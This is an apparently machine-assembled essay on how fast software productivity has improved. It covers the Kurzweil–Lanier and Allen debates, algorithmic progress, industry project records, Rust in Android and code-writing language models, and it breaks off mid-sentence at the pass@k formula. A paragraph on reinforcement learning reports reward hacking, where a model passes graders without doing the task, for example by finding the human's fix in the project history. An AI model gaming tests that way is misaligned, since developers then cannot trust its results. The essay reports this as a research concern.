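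As for slow programs, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try a day's work on a 15-year-old computer. He thought faster hardware would soon have removed the delays if users had not kept asking for more functions. This is a good answer to the indexing story.

Kurzweil's main evidence of progress was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, could not process continuous speech, needed three hours of training and was not very accurate. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, processed continuous speech, needed five minutes of training and made far fewer mistakes.

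That is a 10,000-fold gain in words of vocabulary per dollar over 16 years, or a doubling about every 14 months. Much of the gain may have come from hardware. Over 16 years, computing per dollar grows about 1,600-fold at Lanier's doubling time of 18 months, and about 65,000-fold at Kurzweil's 2001 doubling time of one year. A vendor that sells more copies of a program can also lower its price, even if its programmers are no more productive. The comparison therefore shows that customers were getting much better software for their money, but it doesn't show that software had become easier to write.

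Kurzweil conceded that programmers' productivity was growing more slowly than hardware, doubling every six years by his estimate, but he stressed that the growth was exponential. This matters less than it seems to for his forecast that the software of human-level intelligence would arrive by around 2030. At his estimated rate, programmers would become about 28 times as productive from 2001 to 2030, after 4.8 doublings. Nobody knew whether that would be enough to write such software by hand, and Kurzweil expected to get the design from another source instead.

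### Copying the brain

That source was the human brain. Kurzweil expected $1,000 worth of hardware to match a brain's computing capacity by 2020, and thought researchers would need about ten more years to work out the brain's methods and reproduce them in software. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions involved in hearing. When Watts fed his model's output into a speech recogniser, the combined system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

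Kurzweil thought the design would be of manageable size. By his estimate, the genome contains about 23 million bytes of information once the repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genome cannot list all those connections, so it specifies processes that start out partly random, and the connections then organise themselves as the person encounters the world. An engineer could likewise write a fairly compact program and leave most of the detail to form through learning.

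Kurzweil based his answer about brittleness on this point. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers typically used self-organising methods. These included neural networks; Markov models, which estimate how likely one thing is to follow another; and genetic algorithms, which make random variations of a solution and keep the best. Kurzweil said such methods can produce subtle behaviour that their designers did not write and could not have predicted. He said they were not "an easy short cut" but could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed rules.

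Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". A speech recogniser based on probabilities does not require perfection. If a speaker slurs a word, the program assigns a slightly lower probability to its interpretation, but it does not crash. Kurzweil was therefore right that not everything a computer does is brittle.

But his answer is about the system that does the work, and in autonomous software engineering that work produces another program. A neural network may handle a vague request or detect its own mistake better than a set of rules would, but if it writes a clinic's booking system, the result is still ordinary code, and one wrong character can stop it from working.

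Both men doubted that evolutionary methods would be enough on their own. Lanier pointed out that more than a decade of work on evolving programs had not improved software in general. He wrote that he loved Darwin but "won't count on him to write code". Kurzweil agreed that a large genetic algorithm would not reach human intelligence by itself, because it would get stuck on solutions that no small change could improve. He planned to combine self-organising methods with what researchers learned from the brain.

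In his 2005 book, Kurzweil called this dispute "the criticism from software" and answered it at more length. He repeated that software was improving more slowly than hardware but was still accelerating, and added that search engines and games now routinely used AI techniques that had been research projects ten years earlier. His main argument was still about the brain. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, summarizes his argument that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially because the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never compared the speed of this process with that of hardware or expressed it in years. The argument therefore doesn't show that the software would arrive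 in time. Doubling the size of a database also doesn't necessarily double anyone's understanding of the brain.

### The complexity brake

The second round came in 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this step of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They did not rule out a singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, but they thought it was a very long way off, and certainly later than Kurzweil's date of 2045.

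Allen and Greaves argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. Someone also had to write more intelligent software, which would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They said researchers were only beginning to acquire this understanding, and they expected progress to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to go further, and their theories become more complicated. Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, and some force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

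Suppose such a brake makes each new level of understanding take twice as much research as the one before, and the amount of research done each year also doubles. Scientists would then gain about one level a year, a steady pace, even though their effort grew exponentially. So exponential growth in scanners and data, which Kurzweil could document, does not establish exponential growth in understanding. But to show that the brake puts the goal out of reach by a given date, one would also need to know how many levels remain.

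AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* makes a similar criticism. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Allen considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it from scans, or building something equivalent from scratch. He judged each unlikely to succeed by 2045, but argued mostly in qualitative terms. Saying that progress is slow and the goal is distant does not show that researchers will miss a particular date, and AI Impacts called for comparable measurements of progress in both fields.

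*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), on the blog Al Fin, prints long extracts from both sides. Allen and Greaves had warned that Kurzweil's laws of progress were not physical laws and "will work until they don't". Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable although the path of any one molecule is not. He thought the overall trend in computing was predictable in the same way, although no single project was. The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists know why the random movements of the enormous number of molecules in a gas average out. Technology depends on far fewer projects, and they tend to succeed or fail together because they share methods and funding.

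Kurzweil also disputed how much there was to understand. He wrote that the cortex contains on the order of a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms with massive repetition, so researchers would not have to study each circuit separately.

Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write the software without a deep understanding of cognition, and Kurzweil expected that understanding to come from the brain. Later events undercut both assumptions. The developers of later language models had no complete theory of cognition and no map of the brain. They knew how to adjust a network until it did well on its training data, but often could not explain how it did so. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it slowed AI much less than Allen and Greaves expected, because researchers found methods that did not depend on neuroscience. Kurzweil's optimism held up better than his proposed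 route to AI, although that route included self-organising methods.

### What faster algorithms can prove

In 2011, Kurzweil gave another answer that did not depend on the brain. He pointed to gains in linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way for a factory to fill its orders with the machines and staff it has. The example came from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. According to *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), from the University of Washington's computer science department, the advisers concluded that improvements in algorithms often brought far larger gains than faster processors. An algorithm is the step-by-step method a program uses, and a better one can solve the same problem faster on the same machine.

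The mathematician Martin Grötschel reported that linear programming algorithms for one production-planning problem had become about twice as fast every year from 1988 to 2003. Over those 15 years, the yearly rates compound to a speedup of about 44,000-fold, not counting any gain from hardware.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at whether such gains were typical. She thought Grötschel had very likely chosen his problem because it showed a large speedup. She also cited figures for another kind of linear programming, in which algorithms became 3,300 times faster before 2004, while hardware became 1,600 times faster. These algorithms then improved little up to 2011, so their gains had nearly stopped by the time Kurzweil relied on linear programming.

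Her own survey found a wide range of rates:

| Field | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logical satisfiability | 5 to 15% a year in recent competitions | None |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled every year | None |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Exponential gains in effective speed | About half |
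| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | Not separated |

Satisfiability programs search for a combination of true and false values that meets a long list of logical conditions. Mixed integer programming is like linear programming, except that some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of machines a factory buys. Satisfiability programs improving by 5 to 15 percent a year double in speed every 5 to 14 years, while mixed integer programming doubles in speed every year. Over ten years, a 5 percent annual improvement makes programs 1.6 times as fast, and doubling every year makes them about a thousand times as fast. Across the fields she studied, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

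How the problems were selected may explain part of the spread. Grace trusted competitions, whose organisers plan the measurement before they know the results, more than surveys that pick their problems afterwards. In satisfiability, those surveys showed much faster progress than the competitions did. This partly supports Lanier's suspicion about chosen points, but problems that nobody had chosen for their speedups also got steadily easier to solve. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) similarly complained that earlier claims in the wider literature had often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems, so they drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

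Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. If programmers keep doubling the speed of a chess program, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its rating, which predicts how often it will win, rises only linearly. Even so, a program that gains 50 rating points a year will be 500 points ahead of its older version after ten years, and should take about 95 percent of the points in a match between them.

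All this is good evidence against the claim that software in general had stood still, but weak evidence about building software, because an algorithm's speed doesn't measure how productive programmers are or how reliable their code is. Someone planning a factory's work with a solver that runs 44,000 times faster still has to find out the factory's limits, express them correctly and change them when a machine breaks down. Grace herself warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones that people care about.

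### Speech and translation

While complaining about the state of software, Lanier had admitted that he was "not being entirely fair". He wrote that speech recognition and language translation had improved, although the core techniques of software had not kept up with hardware. He treated the two fields as exceptions, but they were early examples of what learned systems could do. Neural networks later became the main method in both fields, before they learned to write code.

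Nobody could have inferred this from the trends of 2013. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), Edward Lazowska, who helped lead the work behind the 2010 report, thought progress was harder to measure outside numerical tasks. But he took recent advances in speech, vision and language as signs that algorithms were improving there too. The experts Grace cited were much more pessimistic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in an email that translation researchers were working very hard for tiny improvements. He thought software for language and vision usually levelled off well below human ability, though he mentioned one startling recent success in vision by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher, believed that error rates for transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20 to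 50 percent.

Moore had also extrapolated from studies in which errors fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. He estimated that a system would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to transcribe broadcast news without errors. The lower figure is about a century of listening for 16 hours a day. A company with enough recordings and computers could have used this estimate to decide what to try, although in 2013 it looked like a reason for pessimism.

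AI Impacts later added a note to its summary of Grace's findings, warning that nobody had updated them since 2013 and that machine learning had recently progressed faster. The plateau in speech and translation came from the limits of the methods used at the time. Kurzweil's S-curves allow for such plateaus, but nobody in 2013 could have used them to predict when the next method would arrive or what it would be able to do.

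## What project records from 1978 to 2024 show about productivity and defects

Neither Kurzweil nor Lanier had measured how fast programming was improving. Better evidence comes from consulting firms and industry groups, which have been asking companies since the late 1970s how large their finished software projects were and how many hours they took. The trends they have published are all slower than Kurzweil's six-year doubling, and two show productivity falling.

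### How to count software

The hard part of measuring productivity is deciding how much software a project has produced. Lines of code are easy to count, but one language may need three lines where another needs one. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* (Reifer, 2017) also notes that counting comments and blank lines can add 20 to 40 percent to a program's size.

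The main alternative is the function point, which measures a program's size by what it does for its user. An analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs and stored files and assigns each one points according to its complexity. The clinic's booking form would get the same number of points in any programming language. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, by Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, calls function points the "least bad alternative", partly because most of the work in a software project does not directly involve code.

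### Four sets of records

Quantitative Software Management (QSM), a firm that helps companies estimate software projects, has collected data from its clients since 1978. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* (2024) covers more than 10,000 projects, all of them business systems such as payroll and order entry. QSM scores productivity on an index from 0.1 to 40 that accounts for a project's size, effort and duration. The average was 14.8 in the 1980s, 16.6 in the 1990s, and about 13.5 in both the 2000s and the 2010s.

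QSM's other averages allow a cruder calculation than the index. The typical project of the 1980s took 17,328 hours of work to deliver 71,500 lines of new or modified code, or 4.1 lines an hour. The typical project of the 2010s took 9,213 hours to deliver 23,500 lines, or 2.6 lines an hour.

Premraj and colleagues studied 602 projects from 32 Finnish companies, which contributed data in return for a discount on a commercial database. The database's owners recounted the old projects' function points after 1995, so the counts are roughly comparable throughout. Reifer compared benchmarks from 2000 with 1,000 projects that 93 American organisations completed over the following decade. He cannot publish the underlying data because the companies treat it as secret, so nobody else can check his averages.

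The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a not-for-profit that collects project data from companies around the world, published the most alarming figure. Its *Global IT Industry Productivity Is Worse Now Than It Was 20 Years* (2011) reported that productivity fell 66 percent between 1989 and 2009, based on nearly 6,000 projects.

The 66 percent fall in productivity is probably a mistake. Seven months earlier, Peter Hill, ISBSG's chief executive, had given the median hours per function point in an interview with John (2011) in *Patterns of Success*. They were 7.6 for 1989 to 1993, 6.7 for 1994 to 1998, 11.0 for 1999 to 2003, and 12.6 for 2004 to 2008. Hours rose by 66 percent from the first period to the last, and somebody seems to have misreported this as a 66 percent fall in productivity. Output per hour fell by 40 percent, since 7.6 divided by 12.6 is 0.60. For it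 to fall by 66 percent, the median would have had to reach about 22 hours per function point.

The same announcement also reported that a developer delivered ten functional units a month in the early 1990s and only four by 2008. This 60 percent fall is in speed of delivery, which ISBSG analyses separately from productivity and which depends on calendar time rather than hours worked. At 7.6 hours per function point, a developer working 152 hours a month on one project would deliver 20 function points, twice what ISBSG reported for the early 1990s. The other half of the month presumably went on waiting or on other projects, and by 2008 that share had grown.

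| Series | Projects | Period | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSM | Over 10,000 business systems | 1980 to 2020 | Productivity index | 14.8 in the 1980s, 13.4 in the 2010s |
| ISBSG | Close to 6,000, worldwide | 1989 to 2008 | Hours per function point (median) | 7.6 to 12.6, or 40% less output per hour |
| Premraj and colleagues | 602, Finland | 1978 to 2003 | Function points per hour | Up by about a third |
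| Reifer, commercial | 1,000 with defence, United States | 2000 to 2010 | Equivalent lines per staff-month | Up 31.8% |
| Reifer, defence | As above | 2000 to 2010 | Equivalent lines per staff-month | Up 17.1% |

Even Reifer's commercial figure implies that productivity doubles only every 25 years. At Kurzweil's rate, programmers would have become 3.2 times as productive over the same decade, instead of 1.3 times.

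### Why the records disagree

None of these is a random sample. Hill told John that ISBSG had no data on failed projects and that the companies volunteering data were probably better than average. The consultancy Total Metrics guessed that ISBSG's projects represented the best 25 percent. A constant bias wouldn't affect a trend, but this bias probably changed over time. According to QSM, a quality programme for government contractors encouraged companies to collect such data in the 1990s, then lost momentum as companies adopted lighter methods. The kinds of companies that report data may therefore differ from one decade to the next.

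In both QSM's and ISBSG's data, most of the decline came in one step around 2000. Programmers are unlikely to have suddenly become much worse at their jobs. QSM suspects that the late 1990s looked unusually good because companies were running large projects to fix two-digit years in old programs, and this work needed little original design. Java also overtook COBOL as the most common language in QSM's data after 2000. Hill said that productivity is terrible when a company first adopts a new language, then improves over about two years to twice the old level. Many companies switching at once would therefore lower the average for a while.

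ISBSG's *The Impact of Team Size and Software Size on Project Delivery Rate* (2010) found that project size and team size were the two most important influences on hours per function point. According to Hill, teams of one to four developers took a median of 6 hours per function point, and teams of nine or more took 13. The average can therefore rise from one sample to the next because more of the projects have large teams, even if no team has become slower. If 70 percent of the projects in a sample have small teams at 6 hours and the rest have large teams at 13, the average is 8.1 hours. If the proportions reverse in the next sample, the average rises to 10.9, or 35 percent more.

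In QSM's data, larger projects score higher on every measure of productivity. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the average amount of new and modified code per project fell by 67 percent, and the average number of function points by 59 percent. When QSM checked 1,000 business systems from 1996 to 2011, it found that productivity had fallen on both its own index and function points per person-month, but projects had also become smaller. Economies of scale are less clear in other data. In Finland, a maintenance job twice as large took only about two thirds more hours, but hours for new programs rose almost exactly in proportion to size.

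Premraj and colleagues give the best example of how a changing mix of projects can hide a trend. Insurance and banking were the least productive sectors in their data, and their share of the projects grew. The researchers found no improvement in productivity after 1992 until they adjusted for sector, and the improvement they then found was weaker than in the 1980s. Output per hour doubled in banking, from 0.116 to 0.237 function points, but didn't change in manufacturing. The company that did the work explained 26 percent of the variation in productivity, and the year explained 8 percent.

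QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* reports that lines of code per person-month fell by 19 percent in its data from 1994 to 1995 and by 26 percent the year after, a total of 40 percent. Howard Rubin found a fall of 59 percent over the same two years. No plausible change in skill or tools could explain falls this large. *Understanding Software Productivity*, a survey of the research, concluded that the choice of measure determines how much improvement people find, whether or not any took place.

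### When reuse looks like decline

Most projects reuse code from earlier projects or include components that programmers bought or downloaded for free, much as McIlroy had hoped in 1968. QSM counts only new and modified code towards a project's size. Reifer converts all code into "equivalent" new lines, counting a reused line as 0.15 of a new one, a line generated by a tool as 0.08, and a line carried over unchanged from the previous version as 0.02.

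These rules can reverse a trend. Suppose that in 1995 a team builds the clinic's booking system from scratch, writing 40,000 lines in 10,000 hours. In 2015 another team replaces it with a system that also takes payments, sends reminders and works on phones. This team takes 90,000 lines from existing components and writes 10,000 lines of its own. The team spends 4,000 hours, mostly choosing the components, learning how they work, connecting them and testing the result.

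| Way of counting | 1995 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines per hour | 4.0 | 2.5 | −38% |
| Equivalent lines per hour, with Reifer's weights | 4.0 | 5.9 | +47% |
| All delivered lines per hour | 4.0 | 25.0 | +525% |

The clinic pays for less than half as much labour and gets a better system, yet its programmers appear much less productive by the first count. Counting function points doesn't necessarily solve this, because QSM leaves reused functions out of those totals too. The last row overstates the gain because it leaves out the cost of writing the components, but thousands of other buyers share that cost.

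Reuse also changes what developers still have to write. Component makers supply what many customers need, such as logins and calendars, so the remaining custom work consists largely of rules specific to one customer. Slow output on this work would fit Brooks's view that better tools don't reduce essential complexity. It would also fit with users getting far more software per hour of labour than they used to. The records aren't enough to tell how far each is true, and QSM notes that fewer and fewer projects report how much code they reuse.

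Function points also miss much of what makes software valuable. A search box that finds only exact matches has about the same count as one that handles misspellings and ranks results sensibly. A booking system for one clinic may have the same count as one that serves a whole country without slowing down, although the second is much harder to build. If customers came to expect more speed, security and polish, programmers would have had to spend more hours on each function point. Reifer similarly attributes his modest growth rates to tougher requirements and larger, more complex products.

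### What the trends predict

These figures still support a weak version of the claim that software productivity has grown slowly. No series shows people's productivity at writing new, custom software improving anywhere near as fast as hardware. But the extrapolation requires a specific rate. The ten doublings in the earlier example of autonomous software engineering would take sixty years at Kurzweil's rate and about 250 years at Reifer's commercial rate, and would never happen at ISBSG's rate, because productivity is falling.

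The choice of database therefore determines the answer, and small changes to a single database can matter too. According to QSM, an earlier QSM study found an index of 14.4 for the years after 2010, so productivity seemed to be recovering. The 2024 study used a different sample and found an index of 13.4, which no longer showed a recovery.

Output differs widely between companies and sectors even among human teams, which is a reason to be careful about applying the human average to AI.

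### Defects as a choice

Productivity figures usually leave out quality. Reifer estimates that releasing a telecommunications program with 3 to 10 defects per thousand lines, instead of 1 to 3, raises productivity by 18 to 40 percent. The middle of that range is close to the total productivity gain of his commercial companies over a decade. Hill reported that offshored projects were about 10 percent more productive than domestic ones but had almost three times the defect rate.

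There is less long-run evidence on defects than on productivity, since only 44 percent of the projects in QSM's database report defects. ISBSG announced in 2011 that quality had improved, but its evidence was that the share of projects using formal quality assurance had grown from almost none to nearly 80 percent. Hill had told John that the defect rate itself was flat over fifteen years. Reifer also found roughly constant defect rates over the decade he studied.

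QSM's figures show no sign of a large improvement in code quality. Teams found more defects per line before release after 2000 than in the two decades before, which could mean that they made more mistakes or tested better. Newly released programs also ran longer between defects in their first month of use, with the median rising from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the 2010s. Together, these changes may reflect better testing, as QSM concludes, but projects had also shrunk by two thirds. If the number of defects per line at release had stayed the same, and people had used the programs equally heavily, the interval should have roughly tripled. It grew by only about half. This doesn't establish that code became worse, because heavier use and the reused code that QSM doesn't count may account for some of the difference.

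Reifer's explanation for his constant rates is that the companies had set them as goals. This fits Parnas's account of managers who release a program once new errors become rare enough. If managers keep the same threshold, better tools let a team release sooner or attempt something bigger, and customers see about as many defects as before. A flat defect rate is then evidence of what companies and their customers will tolerate. It is poor evidence of a limit on how reliable software can be, although greater reliability may well be expensive.

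### Memory errors in Android

Security flaws are a cleaner test, because one common kind depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 20 characters and receives 200. In C or C++, the languages of most operating systems, the program may write the extra characters over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most errors of this kind, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when it tries to write outside the space set aside.

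Memory errors have typically accounted for about 70 percent of vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit, across the software industry, according to Google (2024). In Android, Google's system for phones, the share was 76 percent in 2019. Around that time, Google's developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone except to fix bugs. The share fell to 24 percent by 2024 and went below 20 percent for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

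The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaws became more common. Google expected 36 for the whole of 2024. The number fell this far even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages that year.

Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, and that people gradually find and fix them. If a vulnerability survives for an average of λ years, the share that remains after t years is

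remaining share = e^(−t/λ)

If vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, 13.5 percent remain after five years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Using the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, Google puts the difference at 3.4 times. Once developers stop adding new unsafe code, the old code becomes safer as it ages, without a full rewrite. But researchers can estimate lifetimes only from vulnerabilities that somebody has found, and a better search could expose many more in old code.

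Memory vulnerabilities are much rarer in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. Vander Stoep puts the historical density in C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release. An estimate based on one case is uncertain, and people have had less time to attack the Rust code because it is newer. But even if it contained 20 more undiscovered vulnerabilities, the density would be about 4 per million, more than 200 times lower than in C and C++.

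Rust did not slow the developers down either. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25 percent less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison is fairer because many of the same developers wrote both, but Google did not assign the work at random, and some of the C++ changes may have involved old code that was harder to work with.

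In Brooks's terms, most of Android's memory vulnerabilities were accidental complexity. They came from the programming language, and they became rarer when developers changed languages, even as they kept adding code. The new language applies the same checks whether a person or an AI writes the code.

Companies had reasons for not switching earlier. C and C++ are fast and give close control of the hardware, and many older safe languages pause occasionally to free memory, which is unacceptable on some devices. Existing code is also hard to replace. A phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of mostly proprietary code that vendors have built up over decades, and Jacobs, in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, considers a rewrite unrealistic in the near term. Google instead added 371 kilobytes of Rust to the Pixel 10's modem to process the incoming replies that tell the phone where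 to find services on a network. Attackers can easily reach this part of the modem. The rest of the modem's code is largely unchanged, for reasons of cost and ownership as much as technology.

Rust's memory safety checks will not detect that the clinic's program lets one patient read another's records, because the program uses memory correctly and breaks a rule that only the clinic knows. Memory safety also doesn't let software keep working, even partly, after an error. In the one near miss that Vander Stoep describes, another safeguard in Android made the error cause a visible crash instead of silent damage. The crash kept attackers out and helped Google find the mistake, but the program still failed.

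## Programs that learn to write programs, 2012 to 2024

Project records describe software that people wrote. Language models began to write useful code around 2021. They improve differently, by learning from examples of code and from the results of running it.

### From predicting text to passing tests

A language model starts as a neural network with random connection strengths. Developers cut a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. A training algorithm then adjusts the connections slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. To write new text, the software picks a token from the network's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats.

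A network trained to predict text can write programs because programmers often describe a piece of code in English just above it. To predict the code well, the network has to learn some of how the description relates to the code. After the words "return tomorrow's bookings", for example, the most probable continuation is code that returns them. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could write a few simple programs although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so.

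OpenAI next developed Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team collected 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, and continued training its models on it. Further training on narrower material like this is called fine-tuning. Each tenfold increase in model size cut the error in predicting code by about 26 percent.

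Much public code consists of settings files and scripts that have little to do with answering a request. Chen and colleagues therefore gathered about 50,000 small problems with tests, discarded those Codex could not solve in 100 attempts, and fine-tuned it again on correct solutions to the rest. Codex then solved 37.7 percent of the problems in their own test set on the first attempt, up from 28.8 percent.

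Up to this point the model only imitates human-written code. Its training treats a working program that differs from the human's solution as a bad prediction, and a copy with one fatal typo as a nearly perfect one. Reinforcement learning fixes this by rewarding results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about this method for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). The model gets a task, such as fixing a bug in a project, and makes many attempts. A grader, often a set of tests, scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

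If a model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solved at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on earlier training stages to produce a model that sometimes writes a correct program.

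The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) describes how researchers had used test results and compiler errors as rewards in smaller systems for years. Leading laboratories adopted this method on a large scale with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, applying it first to mathematics and code because the answers were easy to check.

### What tests can and cannot grade

Lanier complained that software has to be perfect. The same strictness makes code unusually good training material, because a computer can run a program in a fraction of a second and check whether the result is right, without anyone reading the code. This requires tests, and *GenX* (2024) notes that many problems in a popular training set had only a few. Good tasks are also expensive to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 each, not including the cost of training on them.

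Chen and colleagues could not use this feedback for a second model, which they trained to describe existing code in English. No program could check whether a description was accurate, so people had to grade 1,640 of them by hand. The model often left out an important detail, such as the requirement that an answer have two decimal places.

Requirements have the same problem. A test can check that the clinic's program refuses cancellations less than two hours ahead, but not that two hours is what the clinic wants. Design quality is also hard to grade. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. Maintainability is even harder to grade, because a poor structure may do no harm until somebody has to change the program a year later.

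Developers can get some of this feedback in other ways. A second language model can grade code against written criteria, although its judgement may be wrong. MIT's 2025 article called for data on which code programmers keep or throw away and how long bug fixes last. Such feedback is noisier than test results and takes longer to collect, so models are likely to improve more slowly at design and upkeep than at passing tests.

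Even where tests exist, a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug, for example, might look up the solution online or find the human's later fix in the project's history. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as a top concern. It remained a priority in 2026, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year.

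### Computing power, data and algorithms

Three things mainly drive improvement in language models: more computing power, more or better data, and training algorithms that make better use of both. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tried to separate their effects using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It started from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to the error L of a model's predictions:

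L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable connections, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The last two terms shrink as N and D grow. Ho and colleagues treated better algorithms as if they increased N and D, and estimated how fast this increase had to be to explain why newer models did better than older ones of the same size.

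The researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, which adds up to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. Developers' actual use of compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and the researchers estimated that this growth accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance. They also warned that nobody had directly observed an efficiency gain as large as 22,000-fold, and that their method could not distinguish better algorithms from better data.

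Several later studies revised the estimate. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) pointed out that some developers have better methods that outsiders cannot see, and that this may affect how much compute they choose to use. The formula could then attribute progress to the wrong cause. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 paper, accepted that progress might be up to nine times slower than he had estimated.

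Other researchers got higher figures by looking for newer models that matched older ones' capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this approach to check its main method but describes the results as quite unreliable because there were few models to compare. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used the model with the least training compute at each level of capability.

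| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 times | Formula fitted to 231 models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 times, ranging from 2 to 400 | Matching models by capability |
| MIRI | About 60 times | Least compute at each capability level |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as converted by Epoch AI | 2.2 times | Small experiments, extrapolated |
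| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 10 times | Ho's judgement of all the evidence |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments instead of historical records. The researchers removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

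In experiments, the advantage of the transformer, a network design from 2017, over the older LSTM it replaced grew with compute, from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the results account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, so the exact figures are very uncertain, but the experiments show that a gain can depend on scale.

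Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the effect of better data is far larger than that of most recent algorithmic changes. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the output of a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

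People have become better at programming mostly through better tools and habits, which spread slowly. Each programmer has to learn a new language, and, as Hill observed, a company may need two years to benefit from one. A laboratory can train a model once and give every customer the improved version on the same day. It can also buy more compute, whereas a software company that spends ten times as much cannot make its programmers learn ten times faster.

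People still learn far more from each example. Codex trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, more than any programmer reads in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to solve more of their test problems than Codex did after one introductory course. The models' advantage comes from having more data and compute, so their progress could slow if developers ran short of either. Ho and colleagues measured efficiency by how well models predicted Wikipedia articles and newspaper text, not by whether they could write a working program.

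### Codex and HumanEval

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a short description, such as "return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions", and the model writes the code. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. They wrote the problems themselves because the answers to most published ones were already on GitHub, so the models could have seen them in training.

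They scored the models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

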